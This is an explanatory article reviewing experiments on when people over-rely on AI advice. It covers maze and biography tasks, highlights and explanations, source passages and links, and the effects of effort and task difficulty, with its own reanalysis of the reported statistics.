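The researchers paid 180 people to identify objects in distorted images and offered some of them bonuses for doing so without the AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had solved the image alone. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had solved the image alone and the AI had low confidence on it. The bonuses reduced over-reliance. The selective bonus also improved the results of people and AI together, while the bonus on every image led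 some people to put the payment ahead of accuracy.

The formula suggests why. If solving an image takes effort worth 1 penny and the person is right 80% of the time, the bonus on every image makes working alone pay better than accepting even a perfect AI's answer. The incentive in Study 4 was different because it rewarded right answers however people reached them.

Rewarding accuracy does not always improve it. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance-based pay raised the quality of online work only on tasks where extra effort improves the result. Someone who looks carefully enough at a path drawn through a maze will find the mistake, but someone checking facts may work just as hard and still miss it.

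The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) are consistent with the maze result. When money was at stake, people asked for AI advice less often, and those who received advice were more likely to override it and answer correctly.

Outside experiments, people also report checking more when more is at stake. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* often skipped checking simple facts and things that did not matter to them personally. One said they were more likely to check when a mistake would have a greater impact, when they could not judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when the answer seemed illogical. Not being able to judge an answer makes it harder to check, but it can also give people more reason to look for outside help.

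### How much is an explanation worth?

Study 5 measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. It used effort discounting, a method from psychology for estimating how much people value an easier task. The 76 participants first worked through mazes with the AI, both with and without explanations. They then made a series of choices:

1. The first choice was between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze that also came with the explanation, for 50 credits.
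2. If the person chose the explanation, the pay for that option went down for the next choice. If they did not, it went up. The other option always paid 100 credits.
3. After five choices, the researchers subtracted the final offer from 100. The result is the number of credits that the person would give up for the explanation.

Suppose someone would give up 30 credits for an explanation, and so accepts any offer of the explanation plus at least 70 credits. The offers should approach 70, with each change half as large as the one before. The formula printed in the paper produces a different sequence, because it sets the next offer after an acceptance to the average of the current and previous offers.

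| | Offer if each change is halved | Person takes the explanation? | Offer by the printed formula | Person takes the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice 1** | 50 | No | 50 | No |
| **Choice 2** | 75 | Yes | 75 | Yes |
| **Choice 3** | 62.5 | No | 62.5 | No |
| **Choice 4** | 68.8 | No | 81.3 | Yes |
| **Choice 5** | 71.9 | Yes | 71.9 | Yes |
| **Final offer** | 70.3 | | 76.6 | |
| **Estimated value** | 29.7 | | 23.4 | |

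Under the printed formula, if someone took the explanation for 50 credits and then for 25, the next offer would be 37.5, but the paper's description implies that the offer should fall again. This may just be a misprint. If the software used the same formula, even someone who always chose the explanation would be assigned a value of 67 credits instead of 98, so the results would understate strong preferences.

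Half of the participants compared drawn paths on easy and medium mazes, and valued them 17.0 credits more on medium mazes (5.2 to 28.7). The other half compared the two kinds of explanation on medium mazes, and valued drawn paths 18.6 credits more than written directions (9.5 to 27.8). Based on the coefficients in Vasconcelos and colleagues' workshop paper, the first group valued a drawn path at an average of about 27 credits on medium mazes and 10 on easy ones. The second group valued drawn paths at about 25 credits and written directions at about 7.

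A hundred credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes and 5 cents on easy ones, so people gave up less than 3 cents for a drawn path.

The credits also measure more than saved effort, because participants earned them only for right answers. Suppose someone expects to get 80% of mazes right with only the suggestion and all of them right with a drawn path. Without the path, a maze that pays 100 credits is worth 80 on average, so this person would give up 20 credits for the path even if they didn't mind the effort. On easy mazes, where people rarely went wrong, the path could add almost nothing to their expected pay. Better accuracy could therefore account for much of the difference between easy and medium mazes. The result still supports the broader claim that people value explanations more when they are more useful.

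### From mazes to other decisions

There is fairly strong evidence that effort and reward affect how often people check in the maze task. Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses for every experiment except Study 3, and drawn paths reduced over-reliance on the AI in two separate groups when the mazes were hard. However, the researchers inferred checking from people's final answers.

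The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations. Every drawn path was accurate when the AI was right and visibly broken when it was wrong, and nobody needed special knowledge to see the break. Highlights on the words that influenced an AI are not guaranteed to show whether it was right. Some participants enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to put in effort, and mistakes had little or no consequence for them.

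Higher stakes would not necessarily lead people to check more at work. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which doctors had no time to read explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. A wrong diagnosis matters far more than a wrong maze exit, but a busy doctor also has far less time to spare.

Before the mazes, the researchers ran two experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia texts of one paragraph or five, with or without highlights on the AI's answer. They stopped both early because they saw no sign of a large effect, and they did not publish the estimates. They think that five paragraphs were too easy to skim. Among participants who had the longer texts and no highlights, at least 7 of 17 in one experiment and 17 of 57 in the other mentioned skimming, scanning or searching. This explanation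 is sensible, but the theory's predictions held on mazes only after they had failed on a more ordinary reading task.

In pilot tests, small changes to the screen, such as adding a progress bar or stating the AI's accuracy, also affected the results. The effects may therefore be quite different in size on another interface, even with the same mazes.

Nobody appears to have since repeated the maze experiments with new participants. In *WebXAII*, Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Study 1 as open-source software, which would make a replication easier. They did not have the original mazes, so they generated a small sample of their own, and they did not run the experiment on people. In the computer simulations of *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), over-reliance rose from about 2% to 38% as tasks became harder. This pattern resembles the results of Study 1, but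 it depends on how the modellers programmed the simulated decision-makers, so it is not independent evidence about people.

A closer extension, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), tested 474 people on finding shortest paths through networks and on correcting spelling and grammar, with full, partial or no explanations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from explanations. But in an unplanned analysis of medium mazes from the maze studies, drawn paths made less difference to people who scored higher on this trait. Hard mazes showed no clear relationship. The results may conflict because such people solve a medium maze without help, but make better use of an explanation when they need one.

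## Do explanations help more with easy decisions or hard ones?

Drawn paths made the clearest difference on the hardest mazes. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the experiment with short biographies, where highlighted words seemed to reduce over-reliance only when the decision was easy. Both results can be right, because a large maze and an ambiguous biography are difficult for different reasons.

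### Fourteen misclassified biographies

Zhang and colleagues wanted biographies for which the AI gave a wrong answer that most people would disagree with. They picked 30 of the AI's mistakes and asked 12 volunteers to name the professions without help. They dropped 11 biographies because the volunteers' most common answer matched the AI's, and chose 14 of the rest to cover a range of difficulty.

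In the main study, 200 people each classified nine of the 14 biographies alone and the other five with the AI. The AI had got those five wrong, but they were mixed with 14 additional biographies it had got right, so its accuracy was about 74%. Of the 200 people, 97 saw the AI's answers with LIME highlights, and the rest saw only the answers. Participants got no feedback and were paid £2 plus 1 penny per right answer.

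The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed with one another when they had no AI. If $a$ is the share who chose the commonest answer, then

$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

With five professions, $a$ cannot fall below 0.2, so the score runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the answers are spread evenly. If 60% of people choose the most common answer, the difficulty is 0.5. The elementary school teacher scored 0.055, meaning about 96% of people agreed, and the UCLA surgeon scored 0.474. The hardest biography, at 0.611, described a woman whose centre helps children overcome learning difficulties. The AI predicted psychologist, but the label was teacher. The score doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is right, so a biography that everyone gets wrong in the same way would count as easy.

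People accepted far more wrong answers as difficulty rose, with each 0.1 increase in the difficulty score multiplying the odds by about 1.9. The odds ratio for a score of 1 compared with 0 was 581 (95% interval 205 to 2,181), but no biography scored near 1. People without highlights had 2.99 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer as people with them (1.30 to 6.83). The benefit of highlights shrank as difficulty rose (interaction odds ratio 0.11, 0.02 to 0.64).

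The figure of 2.99 is easy to misread as an average effect. The coefficients in the paper's appendix show that the researchers did not centre the difficulty score, so 2.99 applies to a biography with a difficulty of exactly 0. At other levels, the log-odds of accepting a wrong answer without highlights, minus the log-odds with them, are

$$1.10 - 2.22 \times \text{difficulty}$$

The estimated effect of highlights is zero at 1.10/2.22, or about 0.50, with highlights reducing over-reliance below that point and increasing it above. Eleven of the 14 biographies fall below it. For the schoolteacher, the odds of accepting "professor" were 2.7 times as high without highlights. For the hardest biography, they were about 1.3 times as high with highlights, but this estimate is much too uncertain to be evidence of harm.

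The researchers also sorted the biographies into three groups. Converted from their coefficients, these are the shares of people who chose the AI's wrong answer:

| Difficulty | Biographies | No AI | AI's answer only | AI's answer and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (below 0.25) | 3 | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (0.25 to 0.5) | 8 | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (above 0.5) | 3 | 52% | 74% | 77% |

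The evidence that highlights helped on easy decisions is fairly weak. The increase over the no-AI baseline did not differ significantly between people with and without highlights in any group (p = 0.14, 0.21 and 0.59). On the easy biographies, the gap between 21% and 13% is about nine answers. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.039), and the statistical model accounted for differences between people but not between biographies. There were only three easy biographies and three hard ones, so one unusual biography or one set of highlights that happened to work well could account for much of the pattern.

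Over-reliance rose from 21% on easy biographies to 74% on hard ones, mostly because people made the same mistakes as the AI on their own. On the hard biographies, 52% of people chose the AI's wrong answer without seeing it, so the 12 volunteers had been a poor guide to what the participants would think. For at least one of the three hard ones, the AI's mistake must have been the most common answer. Seeing the AI's answer without highlights added 17 percentage points on easy biographies and 22 on hard ones.

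This may help explain a result that puzzled the researchers. In an optional survey, 91 participants rated how much they had thought about the AI's prediction on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings hardly changed with difficulty (0.22 points between difficulty scores of 0 and 1, interval −0.26 to 0.70). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra reliance on hard decisions was unconscious. But if the AI influenced people about as much on easy decisions as on hard ones, we would expect their ratings to be similar too.

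### Search effort and decision difficulty

A large maze takes effort to search, but someone who keeps looking will find the exit. The biographies are hard for a different reason, which Zhang and colleagues call decision difficulty. A reader can finish the whole text about the UCLA doctor in under a minute and still be unable to choose between physician and surgeon, and rereading it may not help.

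When the AI draws a path through a maze, people don't have to search for one and can simply check whether the line crosses a wall. When it highlights words, they still have to judge whether those words support its answer. Readers who can see that the woman is a schoolteacher can also see that the AI has given weight to the wrong things, but if they are torn between two professions, they have no such standard, and the AI's reasons for either one are likely to look sensible.

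In the cost-benefit model from earlier, more searching mainly makes a check take more effort, while a harder decision makes the check less useful. Suppose a right answer is still worth 10 and solving a case alone still takes effort worth 3. Of the biographies the AI got wrong, people working alone got about 93% of the easy ones and 34% of the hard ones right. If the AI is right 74% of the time, a check that never misses an error is worth at most 0.26 × (9.3 − 3), or about 1.6, on an easy biography. On a hard one it is worth at most 0.26 × (3.4 − 3), or about 0.1, because a person who rejects the AI's answer will probably choose another wrong one.

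On easy tasks, the two experiments differ for another reason. People made almost no errors on easy mazes for the path to prevent. Zhang and colleagues expected the same for easy biographies, but people often accepted a plainly wrong profession. Some participants may have seen the AI's answer at the top and skimmed the text. If so, the highlights could have drawn them back to the text.

The experiments differed in their explanations as well as in the kind of difficulty, because a drawn path always exposed a wrong answer and highlights may not. Written directions did not help on hard mazes, even though the difficulty there was search effort. But an explanation that settled an ambiguous case, for example by citing a surgeon's entry in a professional register, might help a great deal with decision difficulty.

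Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) also tested decision difficulty, using brain recordings, in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*. They had 34 people identify objects in noisy photographs while wearing a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity. Participants had six seconds to choose one of four answers before they saw the AI's answer. In half of the trials, the AI's answer came with a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced it. The researchers used the recordings from the first six seconds to sort each person's pictures into low and high mental workload, which allows for a picture being hard for one person and easy for another.

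People's odds of resisting wrong advice on high-workload pictures were about a tenth of their odds on low-workload ones (odds ratio 0.10, interval 0.03 to 0.21). Heatmaps had no significant effect on accuracy at either workload level. The paper reports identical estimates for how heatmaps affected resisting wrong advice and adopting right advice, so one of them is probably a copying error. On low-workload pictures, people and AI together did better than either alone, with or without heatmaps.

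So the benefit on easy decisions did not reappear, perhaps because people who had already committed to an answer rarely gave in to bad advice on an easy picture. Zhang (2025) covers both experiments in the dissertation *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* and concludes that common feature-based explanations could not effectively reduce over-reliance. That summarizes the two results better than the claim that these explanations work for easy decisions.

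### Does knowing the subject help?

If people need a standard to judge an explanation by, explanations should help more on subjects they know. Wang and Yin (2021) compared two subjects in *Are Explanations Helpful?* In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area. In a pilot test, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject.

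Each person made 32 predictions, giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw one of four kinds:

- which facts matter to the AI in general (feature importance)
- how much each fact counted for or against this prediction (feature contribution)
- similar past cases (nearest neighbours)
- what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer (counterfactuals)

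Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the AI, made them aware of its uncertainty, and led them to trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these. On the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of these aims than the other kinds of explanation did. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people judge when to trust the AI on that task, although they supposedly resemble how people explain decisions to each other. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, which extends the research with a third experiment, found that feature contributions also helped on the familiar subject when the AI model was more complex.

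This supports the idea of a standard, but it fits less well with the claim that people can verify only when they know the answer, because nobody knows whether a particular defendant will reoffend. Participants may have had views about which facts should matter, such as earlier offences, and those views could be enough to recognise a poor reason. The evidence is indirect, because the two tasks differ in much more than familiarity and people may have overestimated what they knew about crime.

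Training in a subject does not guarantee a better standard either. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers whether examples of a tutor's praise were effective. Under the guidelines everyone read first, effective praise recognises a student's effort and not just their ability. The language model GPT-4 gave answers, sometimes with highlights or a written rationale, and 80% of them were right. The last column below converts the group averages into sensitivity.

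| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer only** | | | |
| Tutors | 79.4% | 66.0% | 0.41 |
| Online workers | 86.6% | 75.5% | 0.42 |
| **With highlights** | | | |
| Tutors | 79.8% | 65.4% | 0.44 |
| Online workers | 90.1% | 79.2% | 0.47 |
| **With written rationale** | | | |
| Tutors | 84.4% | 75.0% | 0.34 |
| Online workers | 88.5% | 79.7% | 0.37 |

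The tutors accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than the online workers did, but only because they were less willing to agree with the AI overall. They were no better at telling wrong answers from right ones, and no more accurate without the AI (69.6%, compared with 71.4% for the workers). The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39, so training may not be the reason they were less willing to agree.

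Written rationales made people accept more answers of both kinds, while highlights had no significant effect on how often people accepted either kind. Neither significantly improved accuracy, and both increased the time people spent on each example from about six or seven seconds to between ten and thirteen.

Other research shows the same difference in willingness to accept AI advice among much more experienced people. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research finding that experienced radiologists are more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, while novices are more easily misled by wrong advice.

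An explanation can also give people something to check the AI's decision against when they lack the knowledge to judge it themselves. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, participants decided whether to pick mushrooms with an AI's help. Examples of the most similar mushrooms improved their decisions more than heatmaps or a display of the concepts the AI had detected. This may be because people can compare two pictures even if they can't name the mushroom. The effects varied by mushroom, and explanations seemed most effective when they gave people a reason to doubt the AI.

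### Varying both kinds of difficulty

The best way to separate the two kinds of difficulty is to vary both in the same experiment. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) came close to this in *When in Doubt!*, where 256 people worked in pairs to choose the best of ten travel routes. Some pairs considered four factors, such as fares and travel times, and others considered eight. Some got exact values, while others got probabilities or ranges for things like traffic and weather. The AI recommended the best route in two out of three tasks.

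| | Final answers right | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Four factors | 79% | 56% |
| Eight factors | 62% | 51% |
| Exact values | 91% | 65% |
| Probabilities or ranges | 51% | 43% |

Uncertainty hurt pairs much more than the extra factors did. The AI was right 67% of the time, and pairs with exact values agreed with it about that often. Pairs with uncertain information agreed only 43% of the time, so they must have rejected at least 35% of its correct recommendations. Unlike the people who read hard biographies, these pairs may have struggled mainly with under-reliance.

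Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, gave a similar task to 258 people working alone. When tasks were complex and uncertain, participants relied on the AI more, but less appropriately, and their trust in it did not change. The pairs may have behaved differently because they discussed the advice with each other, though neither experiment tested this.

The two experiments match the two kinds of difficulty only approximately. Considering more factors takes more work, but the pairs took no longer with eight factors than with four, so they may not have done the extra work. Adding probabilities makes a choice less certain but doesn't necessarily make several routes equally plausible. Neither experiment appears to have varied explanations, and no study seems to have varied search effort, decision difficulty and the explanation together. A study could do this with long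 and short contracts that contain clear or ambiguous clauses, and show highlights to half of the participants. If the distinction between the two kinds of difficulty is right, highlights should help most when the contract is long and the relevant clause is clear.

### Sorting real tasks

Finding a clause in a long contract or a figure in a report is mostly search, so an explanation that points to the right place can save most of the work. Judging whether an ambiguous clause permits something, or whether a borrower is creditworthy, is hard mainly because the decision itself is difficult. Zhang and colleagues give the example of medical images, which are about equally complex from one patient to the next, although the diagnosis is clearer in some cases than in others. A pathologist still has to find the suspicious part of a slide before deciding whether it shows cancer, and a marked region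 might help with finding it but not with the diagnosis.

Predictions are even harder to check. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) separates diagnostic tasks, which have verifiable answers about the past or present, from prognostic tasks, which concern the future. It reports that people typically seek the most AI help with prognostic tasks, where the facts needed to check an answer may not exist yet.

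Studies that report only whether a case was "difficult" can mix these kinds of difficulty together. Some studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) measured difficulty by asking participants, while others used the severity of the illness or a model's score. One found that people rated the AI as less useful on difficult cases, and two found the reverse. A task's size is an imperfect measure even of the effort it takes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants expected a diagram with an extra node to take fewer attempts than a smaller one, possibly because the larger diagram's nodes formed a sequence instead of a loop.

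Zhang and colleagues suggest using highlights where people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. This could work if the AI makes mistakes that a person would recognise at once. In the tutoring experiment, however, people working alone misjudged about half of the examples that the AI got wrong and about a quarter of those it got right. The AI tended to make mistakes on the harder decisions, where people's own judgment was least reliable as a check.

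## Does it help more to show the source or the AI's reasoning?

A person who can't judge an answer from their own knowledge needs something to compare it with, such as the text the answer came from. Many AI products now link to that text, while others offer a written explanation of why the answer is right.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of help in an experiment with 162 people. An AI had filled in a table of facts from three news articles about endangered animals. For each article, it listed the study's location, the technology the scientists used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. About 30% of the AI's 15 answers were wrong, and participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

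One article was about the capercaillie, a large grouse that lives in Scottish woodland. The correct main finding was that putting out food for predators cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong version gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. Few people could tell which was right without help from the article.

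A third of the participants could open the whole article and search it. Another third saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the AI's answer. The rest saw a language model's explanation of the answer and could not open the article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported** | | | |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
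| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| **Derived from the averages** | | | |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers detected | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.08), and explanations seem to save almost half the time with little loss of accuracy. However, people who saw them accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right.

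The error detection rate, $D$, follows from accuracy, $A$, and the share of answers accepted, $R$. Right answers that people accept count towards both $A$ and $R$, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the errors that people detected minus the errors they missed:

$$A - R = 0.3D - 0.3(1-D), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A-R}{0.3} + 1\right)$$

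For the explanation group, this gives (−0.057/0.3 + 1)/2, or about 40%. The derived figures are approximate because 30% was only the average share of wrong answers. They agree with the paper's separate analysis of wrong answers, in which the explanation group did worse than each of the other two groups by more than one standard deviation.

At these rates, if someone checked a table of 100 answers, about 18 errors would remain with explanations, 8 with the whole article and 6 with passages. This difference is hard to see in the accuracy figures because people with explanations also rejected only about 1 right answer per 100 answers checked, while people with passages rejected 11.

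The AI's own error rate affects the comparison too. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, their accuracy would be:

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 84% | 92% |
| 30% | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% | 69% |

If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, explanations would give the highest accuracy, even though people would still miss 60% of the errors. These figures are not forecasts, because people might become more or less suspicious as the error rate changed. But they show why explanations can look good in an experiment that uses a very accurate AI and reports only accuracy.

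Participants seem not to have noticed that they were missing more errors. Average confidence was almost identical in the three groups, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. The groups also had about the same trust in what they were shown, whether it was the article, passages or an explanation. But people who saw explanations trusted the AI that had filled in the table more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who saw the article and 4.3 for those who saw passages).

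### What the explanations were

The researchers told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. Participants therefore had good reason to treat a one-sided defence as a second opinion. A model that had checked the answers against the article might have helped them catch many more errors.

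For some wrong answers, the model did not follow its instructions and instead explained why the answer was incorrect. If participants just followed the explanations, the 40% detection rate may largely reflect how often the model did this. The experiment is good evidence about explanations that defend an answer, but much weaker evidence about independent AI checks.

The results also cover only people who looked at the help they were given. The researchers excluded a participant's responses to an article if the participant never opened the full text, opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers, or finished in under 30 seconds. They replaced participants who had two or more articles excluded. In ordinary use, people who never open the source would lower its average benefit. The participants were members of the public with little stake in the table, so professionals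 who depend on the data might check more carefully.

### Short answers and summaries

Irons and colleagues also compared short answers, such as the location or the technology, with answers that listed or summarised several points. The kind of help made no detectable difference to accuracy on short answers. On lists and summaries, people given the whole article were more accurate than people given explanations. They also seemed more accurate than people given passages, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

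Explanations appear to have made people too trusting of these longer answers, and passages too doubtful. People with explanations accepted far more of the answers than the other groups did. People with passages accepted fewer than people with the whole article, probably because three paragraphs did not always cover everything in the answer. If an article spreads its recommendations over several pages, a correct list of them can look partly invented to someone who sees only three paragraphs.

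This analysis was exploratory and covered only five kinds of answer, but the pattern fits the earlier point that checking takes more effort when the evidence is scattered. A reader can confirm from three passages that a study used camera traps, but may need the whole article to check a summary.

### Material for a judgement

Someone who is shown a source passage still has to judge whether it supports the AI's answer. If the passage says that attacks on nests fell from 53% to 22%, for example, the reader has to compare those numbers with the answer. When the AI gives its reasoning instead, it has already made that comparison, so the reader can agree without repeating it.

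Irons and colleagues connect this to older research on automation, which found that automating the search for information often helps people, while automating the decision makes them worse at noticing errors. Blanchard and colleagues similarly argue that sources let people check an answer with less effort, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

A rationale can also contain useful material, such as a quotation or a figure. The reader can check whether the figures support the conclusion, but needs another source to check whether they are true.

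### Search results and arguments for both sides

The experiment by Irons and colleagues extends *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), in which 80 people judged whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection that people had written to fool others. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

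An older version of ChatGPT read ten Wikipedia paragraphs on each claim, then judged whether the claim was true and gave a short explanation. It was right 78% of the time. Some participants saw this explanation, while others saw the ten paragraphs, both, or neither. A fifth group saw one explanation arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false.

People were 59% accurate with only the claim, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation took them about a minute per claim and the passages about two and a half. The results look very different when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

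| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. People who saw the passages instead did only slightly better than those with the claim alone (54% compared with 49%). One reason may be that ChatGPT was given the same passages. It was right on about 80% of claims when the passages contained all the necessary evidence and on 68% when they did not, so its errors were more common where the passages were also less useful to people.

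People who saw only the passages never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so they were judging the claim rather than checking an AI answer. Part of their advantage over the explanation group may come from not seeing wrong verdicts. Irons and colleagues avoided this problem by showing everyone the AI's answer. The earlier study also had only 16 people per group, and each person saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT had got wrong.

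Arguments for both sides greatly reduced over-reliance compared with a single explanation, but people also lost some of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. With a model that is right 78% of the time, the figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, compared with about 76% for a single explanation. (The reported average for the single explanation was slightly lower, at 74%.)

For example, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, when he actually ranked fifth. ChatGPT repeated the wrong rank when arguing for the claim and gave the right one when arguing against it. A reader could see that the arguments conflicted, but needed a reliable list of managers to tell which was correct.

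In 41.8% of the comments explaining their decisions, people said they chose the side whose argument seemed stronger. In another 26.9%, they noted that both arguments led to the same answer, sometimes because ChatGPT had failed to defend the false side. That failure can be a useful clue, but people wouldn't get it from a model that can argue well for anything.

### Links that most people don't open

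In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how links to sources affected 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI, Theta, which was right on four of them. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links or with both.

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test could answer, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The wrong answers were often the more plausible ones, so people accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only Theta's answer.

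| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People opened a source (AI right) | People opened a source (AI wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | – | – |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | – | – |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.0% | 22.1% |

Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The improvement was modest, though, and people shown sources still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

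Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends partly on how accurate the AI is. Theta was right 50% of the time, and people got slightly more questions right with sources alone (52.6%) than with both (51.5%). If the acceptance rates stayed the same, people would do better with both once the AI's accuracy passed about 57%. At 90% accuracy, they would get about 74% of questions right with both and 69% with sources alone. They would also accept more of the AI's errors with both, so sources alone could still be better where errors do serious harm.

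Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions about wrong answers. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, participants chose to write a follow-up question 65.3% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 27.6%, about the same as for right answers. With sources alone, participants wrote a follow-up question for 47.1% of wrong answers and 34.4% of right ones, so they seem to have had some sense of which answers were doubtful.

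Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one for each of the four questions that came with links. People spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a source (2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1).

Opening a source was associated with better decisions. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but didn't open them. The links may not account for the whole difference, because people who chose to look may already have been more careful or more doubtful. Those who looked still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

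Links can also affect people who never open them. Some participants said that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected Theta's answer because it gave no sources. Links would therefore mislead people if an AI cited irrelevant or invented sources. Kim and colleagues did not test bad sources, so their results are probably a best case for links.

In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT on a video call. They opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment, though they may have checked more because they knew a researcher was watching. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. The participant at first thought its answer was right, but noticed and corrected the mistake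 after checking the sources.

### Clicks in ordinary use

People also follow fewer links when a search engine gives them an AI summary. In a Pew Research Center study, 18% of Google searches in March 2025 produced a summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People in the same study clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*.

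Part of that gap could come from the kinds of question that produce summaries. Researchers addressed this problem in an early 2026 experiment, which they describe on ProMarket. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to either ordinary Google Search or a version in which a browser extension removed the summaries. When summaries appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches without any click rose by 34.5%.

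These figures concern ordinary search results, so they do not measure how often people open the sources cited in a summary. Some people who don't click may also have no reason to check further, such as someone looking up a shop's opening hours. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey in which one in four ChatGPT users in the UK said they click through to links. That is close to the rate in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the survey relied on self-reports and was done for a publishers' association with an interest in the traffic.

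### When an explanation gives the error away

Explanations sometimes help people catch an error by contradicting the AI's answer. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but its explanation put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Anyone who did the division could see that Brazil has about half the continent's people, which contradicts the answer.

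Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained such a contradiction. People accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Without any explanation, they accepted about 73%, so a contradiction seems mainly to have removed the explanation's added persuasiveness. The researchers did not test the same question with both a consistent and a contradictory explanation, and only three questions had contradictory ones, so other features of those questions could explain some of the difference.

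Si and colleagues found that people who had only an explanation most often caught errors by noticing a contradiction, which they did in 40.7% of the cases where they correctly overruled ChatGPT. In one case, ChatGPT rejected as false a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that supported the claim. When people who also had the passages correctly overruled ChatGPT, they relied on the passages in 63.5% of cases and mentioned contradictions in only 15.9%.

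Readers can easily check an explanation for contradictions because they need no outside knowledge, but this method works only on badly written explanations. If a model gave consistent reasons for its wrong answers, readers would lose this clue even though the model was no more accurate.

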